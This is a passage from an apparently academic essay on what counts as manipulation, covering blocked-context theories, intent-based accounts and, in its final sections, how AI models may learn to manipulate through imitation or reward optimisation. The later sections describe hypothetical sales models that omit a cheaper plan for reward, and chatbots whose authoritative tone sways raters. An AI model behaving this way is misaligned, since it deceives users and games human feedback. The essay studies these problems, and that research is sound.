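The stakes are also low, because falling for the question doesn't lead anyone to buy something or cast a vote. A customer who will pay for a phone plan every month has more reason to think carefully than someone answering a quiz. The illusion shows a weakness that a manipulator could exploit, but not how much that weakness affects decisions people care about.

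### Repetition and belief

People tend to judge a statement more likely to be true after encountering it several times. Psychologists call this the validity effect. Maillat and Oswald report that it occurs whether people at first thought the statement true or false, and they use it to explain advertising and propaganda. In their terms, repetition strengthens an assumption, which makes a listener more likely to use it when she interprets what she hears next.

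They also use it to explain why people accept the argument that something must be true because everybody believes it. If everybody believes a claim, the listener has probably heard it many times. But hearing a claim often is different from hearing that many people make it. Ozols and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether merely mentioning repetition has a similar effect, and whether the effect carries over from a premise to the conclusion it supports. They acknowledge difficulties in this first round of experiments.

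The validity effect is good evidence that a speaker can make an assumption seem stronger, but weak evidence of blocking, because blocking also requires that the listener fail to reach other assumptions. Someone could find a slogan more believable at the tenth hearing and still remember every objection to it. An experiment on blocking would need to measure both how much people believed the slogan and how many objections came to mind.

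### Iraq and 11 September

The main example in the 2009 paper is the American government's case for invading Iraq. The target utterance is "We must wage war against Iraq". Maillat and Oswald argue that the government linked Iraq with terrorism so that Americans would interpret this statement in the context of the attacks of 11 September 2001 (C). The blocked context, C′, is one in which Iraq had no part in that kind of terrorism. They think C was especially effective because people had what psychologists call flashbulb memories of the attacks, which are vivid, emotional and seemingly permanent.

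Maillat and Oswald find evidence of a deliberate attempt to manipulate in George W. Bush's State of the Union address of January 2003. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Saddam Hussein had recently sought large amounts of uranium from Africa. Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador working for the CIA, had already investigated a report that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Niger and had dismissed it as dubious. As evidence that the attempt succeeded, Maillat and Oswald cite an unidentified nationwide survey in which roughly half of Americans, by the time of the invasion, thought that Saddam Hussein was connected with the September 11 attacks.

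The uranium claim is odd evidence for a link with 11 September, because it concerns nuclear weapons. The survey records what people believed, but the definition concerns which assumptions they used when they heard the case for war. The survey also lacks a comparison. Some people may have suspected Saddam Hussein before the government made any case against him, and about half the population lived through the same campaign without coming to believe in a connection.

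Ordinary deception would explain the survey equally well. Suppose officials led people to believe that Iraq had helped the attackers, and people drew the obvious conclusion. They would have reasoned sensibly from a false belief, and nothing need have stopped them from reaching other assumptions. C′ in this case contradicts C rather than simply enlarging it, so people convinced that Iraq took part in the attacks would need new evidence to discover that it didn't, and couldn't get there by consulting more of their own beliefs.

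A clearer case of blocking would be someone who knew of no evidence connecting Iraq to the attacks, but who never asked whether they were connected because every mention of Iraq brought the attacks back so vividly. There may have been many such people, but we can't use the survey to distinguish them from people who had accepted a false claim.

### A good day for bad news

On 11 September 2001, shortly after the planes hit the World Trade Center, Jo Moore, special adviser to the British minister Stephen Byers, emailed government colleagues to suggest that it was a good day to bury bad news. She had in mind an announcement about councillors' expenses.

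For Maillat and Oswald, the manipulation lies in the choice of day. The announcement itself, which is the target utterance, is not misleading. With everyone's mind on the attacks, which Maillat and Oswald compare to a black hole, an announcement about expenses would seem so irrelevant that people would forget it almost at once.

The case is useful to them because other theories have trouble with it. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation expect one another to give enough information and to be truthful, relevant and clear. Information Manipulation Theory explains deception as a covert violation of one or more of these expectations. Oswald and colleagues point out that a statement like Moore's can meet all of these expectations and still go unnoticed because of when it comes out.

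Moore's case also strains their definition. In the Iraq case, the memory of the attacks is supposed to have made the target utterance seem more important, whereas here it makes the utterance seem too unimportant to think about. Someone who skips the announcement has hardly interpreted it at all, and if the newspapers have no room for it, she never gets the chance, so it is hard to say that people interpret it in the context of the attacks and find it irrelevant. Limited attention and limited space explain the case without any theory of context selection.

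Moore's email is evidence of what she wanted, but not of how the tactic affected the public. To measure that effect, one would have to know how many people missed the announcement but would have noticed it on another day. The email is also the reason the case looks so bad. If a council had chosen that date months earlier, its announcement would have gone just as unnoticed. Anyone who thinks that only Moore's plan was manipulative is relying on her purpose, which the definition leaves out.

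### What would show blocking

Blocking could explain the answers to the Moses question, the beliefs about Iraq and the neglect of an announcement, but so could careless comparison, false information and inattention, respectively. Relevance theory can describe almost any misunderstanding after the event, because one can always suppose that the listener stopped interpreting when the utterance seemed relevant enough. Without an independent measure of effort and usefulness, that explanation adds little to the claim that she stopped.

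Oswald and colleagues say that to settle the matter, researchers would need to link a particular form of words to a change in which assumptions stand out, and link that change to worse understanding than in a control group that hears nothing designed to have this effect. They present this as something linguistics could contribute if such a link can be established, and don't claim that it has been.

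An experiment in a phone shop could test for this kind of blocking. Every customer first reads a leaflet that lists both plans. The seller then tells half of them a story about someone who ran out of data on holiday, and recommends the premium plan to all of them in the same words. Afterwards each customer writes down what she considered before deciding, and then answers a question about the basic plan. If those who heard the story mention the basic plan less often but can describe it just as well when asked, then the story kept them from thinking of something they knew, since ignorance and forgetting can't explain the difference.

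### Does every utterance block something?

When the passenger in Sunstein's example warns the driver of an obstacle, the driver stops thinking about his mortgage for a few seconds. The warning has confined him to a narrow context, as any successful utterance does to some extent. If confining a listener in this way were enough for manipulation, every successful utterance would count as manipulation.

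Maillat's definition doesn't make all communication manipulative, although the subtitle of his *Constraining context selection* (2013) refers to the "pragmatic inevitability of manipulation". He holds that manipulation interrupts the order in which assumptions become accessible, so that the listener misses a set that conflicts with the utterance and would have been the best one to use. The passenger's warning doesn't do this, because thinking about his mortgage wouldn't have changed how the driver took it. The inevitability makes most sense as a claim about listeners. Ozols and colleagues observe that people can judge relevance only within the context they have selected, not against every context they might have selected. A listener will therefore always be open to manipulation, even if most speakers don't manipulate her.

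Requiring a conflict excludes the warning but still counts a lot of ordinary speech as manipulation. A surgeon who mentions only the survival rate may keep a patient from thinking about the death rate, though she can avoid this by giving both. A barrister giving a closing speech would find it harder to avoid, because the jurors have already heard the evidence on both sides and the barrister's job is to keep one side of it in their minds. Many people would call such a speech persuasion rather than manipulation.

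Ozols and colleagues say that a benevolent speaker chooses words to suit the assumptions she thinks the listener already has, while a deceptive speaker changes how much certain assumptions stand out. But a doctor who tells a patient three times not to drink alcohol with a medicine is also making an assumption stand out, for the patient's own good. If she counts as benevolent because of her motive, the definition depends on intent after all. According to Maillat and Oswald's editorial *Biases and constraints in communication* (2013), Maillat defines manipulation, in contrast to persuasion, as an attempt to actively prevent the listener from reaching certain assumptions. His definition also seems to depend on intent, since an attempt implies an aim.

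Oswald accepts that the model is broad. He writes that the same constraints can operate in persuasion and when a speaker makes an honest mistake in reasoning. He calls an utterance deceptive only if the speaker also uses it to pursue a hidden goal. On this view, blocked context explains how the influence works, and the speaker's intention determines whether it counts as deception. This position is coherent, but it is no longer an alternative to the intent-based accounts.

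One can narrow the definition without bringing back the speaker's motive by asking whether the listener, once she had considered the missing assumptions, would have taken the utterance differently and thought that the difference mattered. This question draws on Ozols and colleagues' description of the changes that manipulation produces as worse than they could have been "from the hearer's perspective". The patient who avoids alcohol probably wouldn't complain that nobody had reminded her how much she likes wine, but the customer probably would complain that she never thought of the basic plan. The definition allows that people may manipulate without knowing it, so Noggle's worry that an influencer might not know the listener's own standard is no objection to it.

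Used this way, the definition would no longer count all speech as manipulative, but it would still count some advocacy and some clumsy explanations as at least slightly manipulative.

### Assumptions the listener never had

An assumption is blocked only if something keeps the listener from thinking of it when she otherwise would have. An observer can't easily tell this apart from a case where she would never have thought of it, because in both cases the assumption plays no part in what she does.

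Ozols and colleagues try to mark the difference by requiring that the missed assumptions be known, presumably to the listener. Oswald analyses an exchange from the French presidential debate of May 2012 that meets this condition. Nicolas Sarkozy denied that he was always happy with himself, and François Hollande replied, ironically, that Sarkozy must then be very unhappy with himself. Every viewer knew that people can be somewhere in between. If some of them didn't think of it at that moment, Hollande's reply may well have been the reason.

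The analysts whom the Pentagon briefed are a harder case. Knowing about the briefing would have changed how viewers took their comments, but most viewers had no way of knowing about it until the journalists revealed it. If blocking requires that the listener already know the fact she overlooks, this looks like concealment rather than blocking, although Maillat and Oswald use it to illustrate their model.

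Oswald's condition is looser, requiring that the critical information exist and that it could be accessible to the listener. How loose it is depends on what "could" means. A customer who has never heard of the basic plan could read the price list on the wall or, if there is no list, ask whether the shop has anything cheaper. If anything she could learn by asking counts, almost all information is accessible and the condition excludes very little. But if only what she already believes counts, a seller can avoid the charge of manipulation by keeping his customers as ignorant as possible.

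A defender of this definition can reply that customers nearly always know something relevant. Even a customer who has never heard of the basic plan knows that shops usually sell more than one plan and that sellers like to sell the expensive one. If the seller's friendly manner or confident tone keeps her from thinking of this, he has blocked a reason to doubt him, however little she knows about the plans. This reply covers many cases of concealment, including those of some of the television viewers, who knew in general that governments try to influence the news.

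Not every omission counts as blocking. Whether the one in the phone-plan case does depends on what the user would have thought after a different reply. As with the Moses question, getting an answer gives her a reason to stop thinking. If she would have wondered about cheaper plans after a less definite reply, such as one that listed what the premium plan includes without recommending it, the recommendation blocked that thought. If she would have taken the premium plan either way, the assistant left her uninformed, which may be a serious fault in an adviser but isn't blocking. The same reply may therefore block some users and not others.

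### Pressure with the whole context in view

The father who reminds his child that he may not live much longer isn't obviously keeping anything from the child's mind. The child may know exactly what he is doing, say so, and visit him anyway. The parent who buys the phone to stop the nagging, and Carola, who eats Mark's awful lunch so that he won't hurt himself, may also understand what the other person said and why. If these are cases of manipulation, a definition based on blocked context leaves them out.

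One reply is that strong feelings also narrow the context. A child overcome by guilt may not consider that parents choose to have children, or that she visited only last month. This is probably true of many guilt trips, and a friend could test it by reminding her of these things. If the guilt then fades, her father's words had kept her from thinking of them. If she says that she knows all that and feels just as guilty, blocking isn't the explanation.

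Maillat and Oswald list controlled peer pressure among the strategies that a manipulator may want to conceal, and they hold that social factors can affect how a listener processes an utterance. But social pressure can also work without affecting the listener's interpretation. For example, a worker who joins in with her colleagues because she fears losing their friendship may have understood them perfectly.

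Guilt also can't be treated the way *The Argument and the Honey Pot* treats attraction. A listener who is attracted to a speaker may overrate the speaker's competence, and she relies on her view of that competence to judge what the speaker tells her. Guilt needn't change a daughter's opinion of her father's honesty or judgement. It makes staying at home unpleasant for her, however well she understands him.

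They could follow Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum and deny that open pressure is manipulation, or they could limit their claim to manipulation that works by misleading a listener's interpretation. *Defining Manipulative Discourse* (2009) explains how people process what they hear, so the narrower claim suits it better. That claim would apply to the phone shop and the hospital, where a fuller answer might have changed the person's mind. It would not apply to the father, whose child is putting on her coat even though she has had the fuller answer.

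## Whether people can manipulate without intending to

The father deliberately puts pressure on his child but blocks nothing from the child's mind. Conversely, a sincere speaker can keep a listener from thinking of something that would have changed her mind. Maillat and Oswald describe such a case, which they call second-hand manipulation. People who define manipulation by intent have trouble counting it as manipulation.

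### The sincere disciple

In second-hand manipulation, someone falls for a manipulative message and then repeats it in good faith. Maillat and Oswald mention the followers of a revisionist group, who pass on its creed without realising that it controls how people think.

For example, the founder of an invented creed might want people to doubt a massacre that he knows took place. He tells a newcomer that the winners of a war write its history, and then that the winners published the best-known documents about the massacre. Suppose both statements are true. The first makes her think of propaganda, so she takes the second as a reason for doubt and stops there. She learned at school that the losing side's own records also describe the massacre, but she doesn't think of them. She joins the group, and a year later she repeats both statements to a neighbour, who doesn't think of the losing side's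 records either.

Maillat and Oswald see no strong reason to doubt that a message can have the same effect whether or not the speaker intends to manipulate. The neighbour hears the same words the newcomer heard and interprets them in the usual way. The strength of the effect may differ, though. A disciple might be more convincing than the founder because she has nothing to conceal, or less convincing because she hasn't rehearsed answers to objections.

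They admit that the case is controversial and offer two ways of defending it. One is to say that the disciple relays the founder's intention along with his words, although she doesn't share it. The other is to define manipulation as a set of limits on the listener's interpretation, which doesn't require anyone to have intended anything.

People who define manipulation by intent can use the idea of a relayed intention to say that the founder manipulates the neighbour through the disciple, while the disciple manipulates nobody. In the same way, a forger can cheat a stranger through a shopkeeper who unknowingly hands out a forged note in change, without the shopkeeper cheating anyone.

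But this only works if there is a forger. If the founder was sincere, and over the years the members dropped the slogans that started arguments and kept those that ended them, the group could arrive at the same two sentences without anyone intending to mislead. The disciple would have no manipulative intention to relay, but the neighbour would still overlook the same evidence for the same reason.

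If manipulation consists of limits on the listener's interpretation, the neighbour is manipulated in both versions of the story. So is a customer who doesn't think to ask about cheaper plans because the convinced seller sounds so sure of himself. The earlier objection that the definition is too broad therefore applies here too.

### A tension in the 2009 paper

Maillat and Oswald are inconsistent about intention. They first list five proposed criteria for manipulation (falsehood or insincerity, the speaker's interest, covertness, social inequality and intention) and say that none is necessary. Later they call accidental manipulation hard to defend and assume "some deliberate deceptive intention". A few pages after that, they conclude that "the effect can be triggered unintentionally", because manipulation is the blocking of context selection.

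Their wording is also ambiguous. They describe manipulation as a "strategy" and an "attempt", which both imply an aim. Near the end they call the disciple "indirectly manipulative" and say that their account doesn't rely directly on the speaker's intention. This leaves open whether it relies on the intention indirectly.

On a charitable reading, they are talking about two different things. They say that their model does not need a deceptive intention "at a descriptive level", which may mean only that an analyst can describe what happens to the listener without knowing what the speaker wanted. Intention would then define the act, as in Oswald's account of deception, and blocked context would explain the effect. Just as someone can die of mushroom poisoning without anyone having poisoned her, the neighbour could suffer the effect although the disciple never committed the act.

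Klenk similarly separates the act from the effect. His 2021 paper on online manipulation defines only manipulative action and says that a full theory would also need an account of manipulated action. His chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains in the relevant way. This definition won't always agree with one based on blocked context. If the creed had a dishonest founder, his deceit could be the injustice that explains what the neighbour does. An injustice is harder to find if the creed grew out of the habits of sincere people, though the neighbour's context is just as narrow.

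Separating the act from the effect removes the contradiction, but Maillat and Oswald would then have to weaken their claim. They write that a speaker can "manipulate others unaware", which is a claim about the disciple's act. They would have to say only that she can cause the same effect as a manipulator. If their account of how manipulation works explains only the effect, they still need a definition of the act, and the deceptive intention they first assumed is an obvious candidate.

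### Whether a speaker can hide what she doesn't know about

Maillat and Oswald assume a deceptive intention mainly because they think manipulation is covert. Written out in full, their argument is:

1. Manipulation has to be covert.
2. For manipulation to be covert, the speaker has to hide it.
3. Nobody can hide something she is unaware of.
4. Therefore nobody can manipulate without being aware of it.

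They leave the second step unstated, and it is the weakest. "Covert" can describe something that a person hides or something that goes unnoticed, such as a stone that long grass happens to cover.

They support the first step by observing that manipulation will probably fail if the listener notices it. This suggests that the influence must go unnoticed, but not that somebody must conceal it. The disciple conceals nothing from her neighbour, but neither of them has noticed that her remark about winners keeps him from thinking of the losing side's records. He is no better able to resist this effect than if she had hidden it. The argument therefore doesn't show that a manipulator must be aware of what she is doing.

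That doesn't prove unintended manipulation exists. Klenk points out that an influence can go unnoticed without being manipulative, as when a patient pays no attention to a nurse assisting at an operation. He also doubts that unintentional but covert influence is manipulation.

The first step can also be questioned. Klenk retells a case from Moti Gorin in which Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he doesn't hide why. During a stressful time Wilson starts drinking again, misses work and loses the promotion. In Klenk's own example, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why they appear, but they still make her doubt her decision not to have children. Cardiff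 University cites a 2021 study of dark patterns whose title begins "I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it".

Klenk has another argument, which doesn't depend on our judgements about such cases. Suppose a car salesman flatters a buyer to sell him a more expensive car, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation has to be hidden successfully, the salesman wasn't manipulating him. Klenk objects that what the salesman did can't depend on how alert the buyer was. This requirement would also suggest that victims are partly at fault for not noticing the manipulation, and that governments should teach the public to be more alert instead of regulating the salesmen.

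This argument also counts against a definition based on blocked context, because whether a seller's words block a thought depends on the customer. Both definitions are easier to defend as accounts of what happens to the victim. Klenk considers this defense on behalf of people who define manipulation as hidden influence and has some sympathy for it, but thinks they meant to define the act.

### What warned readers miss

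Maillat and Oswald themselves cast doubt on the first step when they discuss Barton and Sanford's 1993 finding that readers can miss anomalies even when warned. If a warning removes the covertness but the effect persists, manipulation doesn't have to be covert. Maillat and Oswald still maintain that it does, and object only that covertness is too hard to pin down to be useful in a model.

Research on the Moses question illustrates how little a warning can help people notice an error. According to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Erickson and Mattson told participants that some questions might be distorted and unanswerable. Participants still missed the error in 52.3 per cent of their answers to the distorted questions, although they knew the relevant facts. The figure fell to 26.5 per cent in a second study, where participants judged whether statements were true or false and the wrong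 name came at the beginning, as in "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark".

Reading times described by Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) suggest that participants did not simply skim the wrong name. People who were trying both to answer the questions and to notice distortions spent, if anything, longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it. What people are trying to do still matters, since a Glasgow thesis, *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, found that their success at detecting anomalies varied with their instructions and with how much else they had to process.

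Maillat and Oswald acknowledge that Barton and Sanford warned readers that something might be wrong without telling them to look for a wrong word, and they leave open whether a more precise warning would have worked. The experiments are therefore evidence against the view that manipulation fails once people know that someone may be misleading them, but it may still fail once people see how they are being misled. The lower figure for statements that began with the wrong name is consistent with this, since the name was easier to notice there, although the switch from questions to statements may also have helped.

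The experiments are also relevant to intention, because the wording of a question would be the same whatever the reason for the wrong name, and participants weren't told the reason. A quizmaster who had himself confused Moses with Noah could ask the same question and would presumably mislead just as many people.

### Klenk: careless about reasons

Klenk takes a position between those who require an intention to mislead and those who require no intention. In the 2021 paper, Klenk proposes that a person M acts manipulatively towards another person S if and only if:

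1. M aims to get S to do, think or feel something, by using some method;
2. M disregards whether this method reveals to S any reasons that she has to do, think or feel it.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk explains that a method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what she has reason to do because she recognises those reasons. Arguments can do this, but so can a picture or a display of emotion.

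The second condition is about why M chose the method. Someone who wants to persuade S chooses a method because it shows her the reasons, and would choose another if it didn't. A manipulator would use the method anyway, as long as it worked, though he need not be conscious of this. Good arguments sometimes work best, so a manipulator may use them. Klenk describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but discovers that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. Klenk counts this as manipulation. He compares manipulators to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they say is true, even though it sometimes is.

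On Klenk's account, people can manipulate someone they care about a great deal. Parents may have excellent reasons for wanting a small child to go to bed, but they manipulate the child if they use whatever works without caring whether it shows the child those reasons. People can also avoid manipulation without caring about anyone's goals. Klenk's example is a marketer who puts up a poster explaining the real benefits of a new medicine.

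On this account, much everyday influence is manipulative. Klenk acknowledges that this includes very many economic transactions, because sellers don't usually aim to reveal buyers' reasons to them. He accepts this because he doesn't use "manipulative" as a criticism. In his view, whether manipulation is wrong depends on whether the situation calls for persuasion, and lovers and parents often manipulate without doing anything wrong. His position is consistent, but a definition that covers so much selling is little help in identifying the bad sales.

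### Carelessness, recklessness and honest mistakes

Klenk's manipulator, like Baron's, has an aim but need not want anyone to go wrong. Baron's manipulator is reckless about the means, and being reckless requires noticing a risk. A seller who has given the same pitch for so long that he no longer wonders whether a customer needs the plan hasn't noticed a risk, so he isn't reckless. He is still careless in Klenk's sense if he gives the pitch only because it sells. Klenk explains some sulking, charming and pressuring in the same way. These people may not plan to mislead anyone, but they want something so much that they don't try hard enough to persuade.

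In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk uses "negligence" as a technical term for this. In ordinary legal usage, a person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care, whatever their motives. A conscientious seller who tries to show customers their reasons but explains the plans badly might be negligent in the legal sense but not in Klenk's.

The more formal definition in the same paper makes the treatment of honest mistakes less clear. In outline, an influencer has to meet two conditions:

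1. he would have chosen another method if this one hadn't revealed reasons;
2. the method he chooses does reveal reasons.

Under Klenk's definition, an influence is manipulative if it violates either condition. This would make the conscientious seller a manipulator if his muddled explanation reveals no reasons. Elsewhere, Klenk writes as if a manipulator must violate both. The conscientious seller is then not a manipulator, but neither is the politician who gives good arguments for protecting the environment, because her arguments do reveal reasons. The 2021 version avoids this problem because it requires only that the influencer disregard whether the influence reveals reasons.

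Under the 2021 version, whether the disciple is manipulating her neighbour depends on why she repeats the creed. If it convinced her and she wants him to see what she sees, she is trying to show him reasons and isn't manipulating him. If she uses the line about winners because she has learned that it silences people, she is manipulating him, even though she believes every word. A definition based on blocked context treats both cases alike, provided the neighbour overlooks the same evidence in each.

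Klenk's distinction between the two disciples seems right, but it leaves out that the first may have been careless. She cares about showing her neighbour good reasons, but she may never have checked the creed, although an afternoon in a library would have been enough. We can blame her for this without calling her a manipulator, since she would have made the same mistake if she had kept the creed to herself.

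### Influencers that may have no intentions

Unlike the founder, the disciple and the sellers, who all at least want to influence someone, an algorithm that decides what people see on Instagram may not want anything. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson discuss such cases in "Manipulative Machines", a chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's 2022 collection. Their short companion piece, Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, considers an "intention-free" view of manipulation. A simple version might count an influence as manipulative if it acts on someone's desires in a way that bypasses his rational decision-making.

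They test this with the case of Daniel. Because of something another person does, Daniel suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. The influence bypasses his reasoning, but they think the other person clearly hasn't manipulated him. They conclude that we must either revise the view so that it includes algorithms but excludes Daniel's case, or admit that we don't really know what we mean when we say machines manipulate us. They are optimistic about revising it.

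One possible revision distinguishes accidental from non-accidental influence, a difference Cardiff University illustrates with YouTube's recommender system. The effect of a feed designed to maximise engagement is not accidental, whereas the effect on Daniel was accidental if the other person had no idea how he would react.

The same distinction helps explain the disciple's case. Maillat and Oswald suggest that she relays an intention, which is puzzling because she doesn't have the intention herself. But she relays wording that exists because of its effect on listeners. Either the founder chose it for that effect, or the members kept it because it ended arguments. The convinced seller, by contrast, would make his recommendation even if it had never sold a plan.

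Manipulation can't be defined only as influence that isn't accidental, because good teachers keep using the explanations that work on their pupils, and that isn't manipulative. The revised view would still need a condition about the effect, such as blocked context or bypassed reasoning.

Klenk's account has a different problem with machines, which is that it treats being unable to care as a form of carelessness. In 2021, Klenk argued that most artificially intelligent machines couldn't grasp causality, let alone what it means for one thing to be a reason for another. Because they couldn't aim to reveal reasons, they might be unable to influence people without manipulating them. A machine that recommended the basic plan and gave a full and accurate comparison of the two plans would then be manipulating the customer as much as one that hid the basic plan.

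### Four cases

The table sorts four cases by whether the speaker intends to mislead or exploit the other person and by whether the speaker's words block the other person's context.

| | Context blocked | Context not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The founder tells the newcomer that winners write history, and she doesn't think of the losing side's records | Adams openly tempts Wilson to drink, and she knows why |
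| Not intended | The disciple sincerely tells her neighbour the same thing, and he doesn't think of the records either | A passenger warns a driver of an obstacle in the road |

We can test whether people disagree only about a word by forbidding them to use it and seeing whether they still disagree. Without the word "manipulate", both sides can say that the disciple was sincere, that her words kept the neighbour from thinking of the records, and that somebody should remind him of them. Much of the dispute about her is therefore about what "manipulate" means.

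People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the neighbour has suffered the same wrong as the newcomer. Mills objects to manipulators because they treat reasons merely as means of influencing people. The disciple believed her reasons were good, so she hasn't wronged her neighbour in that way. But if the wrong consists in losing the chance to use what one knows, the neighbour has lost as much as the newcomer.

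People who define manipulation by intent disagree about Adams. Under Noggle's Mistake Account, he is a manipulator because he wants Wilson to act against her better judgement, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account excludes him because he hides nothing. Someone who defines manipulation by blocked context could say that their theory is about a different kind of influence, in which case they and Noggle may disagree only over the word "manipulation". But they could also count Adams as a manipulator by claiming that Wilson's craving kept her from thinking about the promotion. This is a factual claim, and it implies that a reminder at the right moment might have stopped her from drinking. Noggle doesn't need this claim, because people can act against their better judgement while fully aware of it.

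All the accounts agree about the founder, who meets both conditions, and the passenger, who meets neither. But they disagree about another case that meets neither condition. Suppose the indifferent seller gives his usual pitch to a customer who already knows about the basic plan, and she considers both plans and chooses the premium one. He didn't intend to mislead her, and he didn't keep her from thinking of anything. Klenk and Baron would still say that he manipulated her, which sounds odd when she decided with all the relevant facts in mind. Put without the word "manipulated", their claim is that he would have given the same pitch to someone who had never heard of the basic plan. That is a factual claim, and it matters because the next customer may not know about that plan.

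## Testing an AI system for manipulative intent

The claim that the indifferent seller would have given the same pitch to a less informed customer is about what he would do in other circumstances. Computer scientists define intent in machines through similar claims, which lets them test for intent without deciding whether machines have minds. In this functional sense, a system intends an outcome if it chose its action in order to bring about that outcome.

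### How a model can learn to manipulate

A model can learn to manipulate people even if its designers never wanted it to. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Micah Carroll and three co-authors describe two ways this can happen.

One is imitation. A language model learns to continue human writing, and some of that writing, including a good deal of fiction, contains manipulation that is often too subtle for developers to filter out easily. The model may then reproduce manipulative wording much as the sincere disciple repeats her creed.

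The other is optimisation for human feedback, in which training adjusts a model to get more approval, clicks or viewing time. If manipulative behaviour gets more of these, training reinforces it. For example, a video recommender might steer people into a long series because viewers who have already spent hours on it are reluctant to stop. Chatbots often sound authoritative even when they are wrong, and Carroll and his co-authors suggest this tone may win over the people who rate the answers.

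In the phone-plan case, the copying version learns by imitation. The sales version is optimised for feedback, which in this case is what customers buy. The brevity version is also optimised, but its reward doesn't depend on how the user responds. These causes are harder to separate in real models, because developers often use both imitation and optimisation. A model might learn an omission from sales copy and keep it because it also raised the reward in later training.

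### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and his co-authors don't settle on one definition of manipulation by AI systems. They describe four features that a definition might use:

- **Incentives:** the behaviour increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change her beliefs, preferences or behaviour.
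- **Harm:** on one proposal, she would have been better off if the system had not acted as it did.

A system with an incentive to manipulate may not do so, because it may have had too little training to learn that manipulation is rewarded. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a model with random parameters could produce a perfectly manipulative reply by a very unlikely coincidence.

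They argue that intent should be included because the other three features can occur together by accident. During training, a model may try replies more or less at random and happen on one that is covert, harmful and well rewarded. If it never gives such a reply again, it seems too strict to say that it manipulated someone.

A practical argument against including intent in the definition of manipulation is that researchers don't agree on how to measure intent or how much of it should count, so a developer who wants to reduce manipulation can't easily use it as a target.

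The random reply is weaker support for defining manipulation by intent than it seems, because an evaluator could exclude such accidents by flagging only what a model does repeatedly. The brevity model is a better example because it leaves out the basic plan every time, but for reasons unrelated to the effect on the user.

### Benefit in place of intent

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, define manipulation without intent. Under their definition, a language agent's communication is manipulative if:

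1. a person registers something from the agent;
2. she responds in a way that benefits the agent;
3. she responds this way because the agent has bypassed her rational deliberation, because she has adopted a faulty mental state, or because she faces a cost from the agent if she doesn't do what it says.

The benefit condition is met when the response serves the agent's objective, for instance by leading to a higher reward. This condition is meant to separate manipulation that the objective encourages from error. Developers can often check it because they chose the objective.

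The sales model benefits from the user's purchase because it gets a reward for it. It is less clear that she meets the third condition, since she did deliberate, though without a relevant fact. Kenton and colleagues' separate definition of deception fits the omission better because it covers withholding information. If the user infers from the model's silence about other plans that no cheaper one would meet her needs, and buys the premium plan as a result, the model has deceived her.

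The brevity model gains nothing from her purchase, because its score depends only on the length of its reply. The copying model gains nothing either. Requiring a benefit therefore separates the three versions without referring to intent.

Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes everything a model learns purely by imitation. If a model that only imitates its training data reproduced a cruel guilt trip from a novel and the user gave in to it, the definition would not count this as manipulation. For this reason, Carroll and his co-authors object to looking only at the objective, since the problem may come from the training data. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may also be too broad, because it could include a moving story or a joke that depends on a brief false belief.

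A benefit can also be a coincidence. Suppose the sales model uses an affectionate phrase that it learned from fiction, and a lonely user buys the plan out of misplaced loyalty. The purchase benefits the model, but the model might have used the phrase even if it had never led to a sale. To tell whether the benefit was a coincidence, we have to find out why the model used the phrase.

### Three definitions of intent

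Formal definitions of intent usually describe a system as choosing between actions based on its beliefs about their effects and the utility of each outcome. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the system's own objective.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. They define three things that an agent can intend:

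1. It intends an *action* if it performs it, could have done something else, and expects at least as much utility from it as from any alternative.
2. It intends to *affect* something if, once that thing is fixed as the action would have left it, some alternative becomes at least as good as the action.
3. It intends a particular *outcome* if it intends to affect the thing in question, considers the outcome possible, and expects no other possible outcome to be better.

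When a patient dies during a risky operation, the last definition correctly implies that the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws on criminal law. In Carroll and his co-authors' summary of the most basic version, a system intends a result if:

1. it had alternative actions;
2. it can observe when the result occurs;
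3. it foresees that its action will cause the result;
4. the result benefits it.

Ashton also covers oblique intent, which applies to side effects that someone knows are virtually certain. A man who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money doesn't aim to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die. Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm mostly through such side effects. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds oblique intent to two existing formal accounts of intent, in a form that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility.

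Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. In the simplest version of their definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good once the same outcome was guaranteed under it. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

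Their full definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing what to do in each situation. If the agent follows policy π and could have followed π′ instead, it intends the outcomes Y when:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have left it]

Here E[U] is the expected utility. Y must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. Otherwise, Y could include irrelevant side effects, which would then count as intended.

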